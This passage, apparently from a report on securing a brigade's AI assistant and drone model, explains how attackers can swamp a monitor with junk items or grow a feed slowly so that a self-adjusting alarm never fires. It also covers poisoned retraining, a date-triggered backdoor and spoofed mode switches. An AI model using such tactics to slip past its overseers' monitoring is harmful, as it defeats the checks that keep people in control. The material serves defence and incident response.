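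An attacker can also target the monitoring. DoD warns of *chaff*, junk data sent in bulk to influence the model's outputs, and of queries and inputs that make the system more expensive to monitor. Suppose a filter catches every hostile news item but also flags 1% of harmless ones, and the duty clerk has time to check ten flagged items a day. On an ordinary day there are five false alarms, so the clerk has time to check them all and a hostile item too. If the attacker publishes 5,000 extra harmless items, there are 55 false alarms, and a clerk who picks ten flagged items at random has a 10 in 56 chance, or about 18%, of checking the hostile one. The clerk can do better by first checking flagged items that have already contributed to a draft request, since items that affected nothing can wait.

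A monitor that adjusts its own baseline can miss an attacker who floods a news feed slowly. Suppose the alarm sounds when a day's news items exceed the average of the previous seven days by more than 50%. An attacker who raises the number by 5% a day stays about 21% above that average and never sets off the alarm, although after 60 days the feed carries nearly 19 times as many items. If the monitor compares each day with the first month instead, the alarm sounds on the ninth day. The comparison month will go out of date, so a named person should decide when to replace it.

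### Telling an attack from mud or a fault

Suppose patrols found 50 trucks this week and the drone model recognised only 36 of them. The brigade treats a count below 40 as a possible attack. Camouflage, autumn mud or a faulty setting could each have caused the low count.

The engineers can first rerun the model on stored images from the summer, when it did well. If it still recognises the trucks in them, the model and its software are probably sound and something about the new images is different. They can then plot the missed trucks on a map. Mud affects every road, whereas an enemy has most reason to hide trucks in the places that matter to him. If the model passes on the old images and nearly all the missed trucks were near two bridges, deliberate concealment is a more likely cause than mud.

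| Cause | Guess beforehand | Chance of passing on old images | Chance of misses clustering at the bridges | Likelihood after both findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud or poor light | 60% | 95% | 10% | 61% |
| Fault in the model or its software | 35% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Enemy camouflage | 5% | 95% | 70% | 35% |

To get the last column, the engineers multiply the three figures in each row and divide each product by the sum of the products. Mud is still the most likely cause, but the chance of an attack has risen from 5% to 35%, which justifies sending a patrol to the bridges. The figures are guesses, and the table omits some causes. A scratched lens, for example, would also leave the results on old images unchanged, so the engineers should fly a second drone along the same roads.

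The same check works for the assistant if the brigade saves some past inputs with summaries that an officer has checked. The engineers run the model on these inputs with its randomness turned off. If the answers have changed, they compare the model file's fingerprint with the accepted one and look for changes to settings. If the file and settings are the same, they should set the clock back to the summer and try again, because a backdoor that waits for a date, like the one in the SilentCall experiments, would change the answers without changing either.

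Diagnosis matters because the usual remedy for drift, retraining the model on recent examples, can make an attack more effective. If those examples include decoys labelled as trucks, retraining teaches the model to identify decoys as trucks. DoD wants the conditions for retraining settled before a system goes into service, and one sensible condition is that someone has checked for an attack first.

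The brigade also has to decide whether the model keeps learning in use. DoD treats this as an operational risk decision because it changes the ways an attacker can reach the model. If the drone model learned from every correction the staff made, anyone who could influence those corrections could influence the model, and last month's test results would describe an earlier version of it. It is simpler for the brigade to keep the weights fixed between updates.

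### The 30-day rule

In the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the AI office to set up a schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. The instruction binds the AI office and, through contracts, its suppliers. It doesn't oblige a brigade to install a model it hasn't finished testing, but a commander whose superiors report monthly on speed may feel pressure to do so.

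Updating quickly may improve security. An enemy who has practised on a copy of the old model has to start again, and a newer model may resist hostile text better. Hegseth wanted updates to reach troops faster than the enemy could adapt. But the 30 days start at public release, so the enemy can get the same model on the first day and practise on it while the brigade is still testing.

Courtney considers the 30-day target incompatible with the months that an authorisation takes. Those months include waiting, so they overstate how long a test of the whole system needs. An invented but fairly brisk schedule for the brigade might be:

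- two days to test the model alone
- five days to attack it on a copy of the system
- ten days to plan an exercise at the headquarters, and five to run it
- seven days for repairs and five to retest
- five days for the official to read the results

That comes to 39 days if nothing goes badly wrong. Planting enough faulty drafts to check the officer again would take over 14 weeks, and by then the supplier may have released another model.

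The brigade can shorten the wait by running the new model in *shadow mode*, where it receives the same inputs as the old one but nobody acts on its drafts. At 200 drafts a night, a month gives 6,000 pairs of drafts to compare. If the two models disagree in 3% of them, an officer has 180 pairs to read, which takes nine hours at three minutes each. Shadow mode needs computing power that the brigade's two servers may not have. It also tests the new model only on that month's ordinary material, so the testers still have to feed it hostile documents.

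Repeated updates also make the test questions less useful. Courtney notes that the Pentagon's test manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. If the brigade sends the contractor every question the model got wrong, those questions are no longer independent. The brigade should give the contractor the score and a few examples, and replace any question it reveals.

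Staff also need a way to undo an update. DoD suggests deploying models in *containers*, which package a program with everything it needs to run, so that staff can return to the previous version. Going back restores any weakness the brigade updated to fix, and an enemy who knows this has a reason to make the new version look faulty.

### Which change needs which retest

People notice model updates because they have a version number, but smaller changes can matter as much. For example, if someone adds "keep it short" to the *prompt*, the standing instructions that the assistant receives with every request, the assistant might stop listing its sources.

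| Change | Example | Retest before use |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The contractor sends new weights | Everything: the brigade's own questions, lawful requests it might refuse, hostile documents, and an exercise before it sends anything unsupervised |
| Prompt | "Keep it short" | Saved inputs with checked answers, and the hostile documents that came closest to working |
| Data source | The database gains neighbouring brigades' positions | Who can write to the source, hostile text placed in it, and the intelligence officer's 20 facts |
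| Tool | The assistant may now book drone flights | Every permitted request, a large set of forbidden ones, and what happens when the officer cancels |
| Connection | Division can now read the summaries | The attack paths through the new link, the network's blocking rules, and whether the official must approve again |

DoD also calls for vulnerability and code scans whenever an organisation adds a model to an AI system. These scans can't replace the retests in the table, because an instruction such as "keep it short" contains no flawed code for them to find.

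Five small changes can each pass a retest and still cause a problem together, so the brigade also needs a full test on fixed dates, perhaps every six months. The automated checks in continuous authorisation could catch an unrecorded change to a server between those dates, but somebody would still have to rerun the tests that use hostile documents.

### Working without the assistant

A *fallback mode* is a reduced way for a system or its crew to work when the AI component is lost or distrusted. The brigade needs more than one, because switching everything off over one suspicious website would give up too much capability.

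| Mode | What the assistant does | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Everything on its list of permitted actions | Nothing is wrong |
| Drafts only | Writes requests but sends none | Somebody doubts its judgement |
| Reports only | Summarises signed battalion reports, with the news and drone feeds cut off | Somebody doubts an outside source |
| Off | Nothing | Somebody doubts the model, its servers or its account |

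Any officer on shift should be able to move the system to a lower mode at once, without asking permission, because an officer who fears having to justify the decision will leave a doubtful system running. Moving back up should require two people, such as the operations officer and the signals officer, and should wait until somebody has found the cause of the problem.

The plan must also cover work in progress. If the officer switches the assistant off ten minutes into a fuel order's 30-minute hold, the order should wait for her on a list that doesn't depend on the assistant's servers, rather than go out anyway or disappear.

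In the brigade's drill, writing a summary by hand took five hours, so four a day would take 20 person-hours, or two and a half people on eight-hour shifts. The brigade could instead write a shorter summary every 12 hours that covers only positions, casualties and fuel. Either way, the staff need practice. Once a month, the operations officer can switch the assistant off for a night without warning, time the first summary and later compare it with the records. In some rehearsals, the officer should leave the assistant running and tell the staff to distrust it, because ignoring a plausible summary on a screen is harder than working without one. A jammed link could also cut off the stock database, so the staff should sometimes rehearse with a printed stock list and a radio.

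#### The drone boats that stopped

A badly chosen fallback can create a new danger, as it did in a US Navy exercise in May 2025. The Navy was launching and recovering more than 30 drone boats from a combat ship off California when more than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a fail-safe. The stationary boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. Shelby Holliday and colleagues reported the incident in the Wall Street Journal on 27 November 2025, and *“Fake It till You Make It,” Huh?* (2025), a blog post hostile to the company involved, quotes their account at length. The shorter excerpt in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reads as if all the boats had stopped, but the longer quotation and The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* both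 put the number at more than a dozen.

The boats relied on Lattice, the Anduril software also used in the Army's NGC2 prototype. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. They also accused company representatives of misguiding the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

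In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky reports that Anduril attributed the towing of several boats to a software fault, which it said it had fixed before testing resumed. It argued that large exercises, which bring together systems built on different assumptions, are the right place for such problems to appear. According to The Daily Upside, it also called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests and said that the stories came from competitors. Anduril is right that a test is the best place to discover such a fault, but its reply doesn't answer the sailors' complaint about its conduct, and the published accounts don't explain which inputs the boats rejected.

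Nobody has suggested that an enemy caused the failure. But if bad inputs make a boat stop, an attacker who can supply them can stop boats without taking control of them.

Whether a machine can stop safely depends on its surroundings. *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters report carried by TRT World, describes another test off California in 2025 in which one drone boat stalled and a second hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. A boat in a crowded exercise might do better to move slowly to an agreed waiting area, though it would then have to rely on its own navigation when something has already gone wrong.

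#### The switch as a target

The control that changes modes can also cause an accident. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* about a test in June 2025. A support vessel was towing a drone boat out to sea with its autonomy mode off. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a remote message that disabled the safety lock, and the boat switched into autonomy mode. Its software required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, so it sped away while still on the tow line, and its swerving capsized the towboat. The captain was thrown into the water and could not take control of the drone. Another crew rescued him, and he was not seriously injured.

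Engineers then added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. A mistaken message released the safety lock by accident, but a forged message could do the same. The brigade should put the assistant's mode control in the command post, require a signed command from a named person to change the mode, and show the current mode at the top of every summary.

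An attacker may also try to get the assistant switched off. If the software switches it off after three suspicious stories in an hour, an attacker needs only three web pages to send the headquarters back to five-hour summaries, and can repeat this whenever the staff recover. Automatic responses should therefore be narrow. Software can cut off the one website, or all the news, but a person should decide whether to switch off the assistant. After six false alarms, the officer may ignore a real one, so the brigade should count false alarms and repair any rule that causes too many.

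### After an incident

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on Wednesday the signals officer finds that a news item received at 2 a.m. on Monday had been planted. It falsely reported that a closed bridge was open. By then the assistant has written eight summaries, each drawing on the one before.

Restarting the servers, which may be the staff's first instinct, would destroy evidence held in memory. They should move the assistant to a lower mode, disconnect one server but leave it switched on, and continue on the other if it shows no sign of tampering. From the disconnected server they copy the memory, the logs, the model file, the prompt and the exact text the model received. Without that text and the model's settings, investigators may never reproduce the failure. Keeping one server out of use halves the computing power during an operation, so the officer in charge has to decide how long the brigade can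 manage without it.

Next they trace where the item was used. If the software attached a record of origin to every passage, a search finds all eight summaries and everything drafted from them. Some of these may draw on the passage without repeating the claim, so a clerk has to read them, and might find three summaries that describe the bridge as open and two convoy orders that relied on it. The commander may also have repeated the claim to division by radio, which no software records, so somebody has to ask him whom he told and then call them.

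The engineers then choose a version to restore. Tuesday's backup contains the planted story, so they need one from before Monday at two. They reinstall the model from a copy that was offline, check that its fingerprint matches the accepted one, and issue new credentials. They can reload the battalions' reports from Monday and Tuesday, because the signatures show that nobody altered them, but they should leave out the news until someone has read it. If poisoned training images have corrupted the drone model, the engineers have to go back to older weights and lose the improvements made since. Whatever they restore still has the weakness that let the story in, so they should test it with the same attack before returning to normal mode.

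The contractor must also report incidents under the 72-hour clause that came up in the NIPRNet case. It has 72 hours from discovering an incident that affects its systems holding protected defence information, and it must preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days. The clause defines an incident as something done through computer networks, so it would cover the theft of training images but probably not a tarpaulin that fools the drone's camera.

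A contractor that waits to find out whether an incident is an attack or a fault may miss the 72-hour reporting deadline. It is better to report early, give the cause as unknown and correct the report later. The contractor's report goes to the department, which may not tell the brigade that night, so the brigade's contract should require the contractor to call the brigade's signals officer within hours of suspecting an incident. Soldiers who discover an incident on the brigade's servers report it through military channels, and should do so quickly because other brigades may be running the same model.

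### Retiring the assistant

When the brigade replaces the assistant, the old one still holds many of the brigade's secrets. DoD says disposal must cover the infrastructure and the model's data, weights, test results, containers and web applications. The weights need care if the model was trained on classified records. The test results are easy to overlook, but the red team's report describes attacks that may still work on another brigade's assistant.

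For data stored in the cloud, DoD accepts destruction of the encryption keys, which makes the remaining data unreadable. The NSA's manual on sanitising and destroying storage devices covers the brigade's own drives. A command post about to be overrun has little time, and overwriting a four-terabyte drive at 200 megabytes a second takes about five and a half hours, while destroying a key takes seconds. Destroying the key works only if the brigade encrypted the drive from the start and nobody kept a copy of the key, so the staff should rehearse it along with the fallback modes.

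The brigade should keep the logs when it destroys everything else. If somebody discovers a backdoor in the contractor's model a year later, investigators will want to know what the assistant read and did. The brigade should move the logs to secure storage at the classification of the data in them, and assign an owner and a date for destroying them.

Before anyone unplugs a server, the administrator should close the assistant's service account, cancel its keys, remove its permissions from the systems that accept its requests and end the agreements covering its connections. The contractor should confirm in writing that it has deleted the brigade's data and any weights it trained on that data. The administrator should then list every account on the logistics database again, in case the contractor's forgotten test account is still there.
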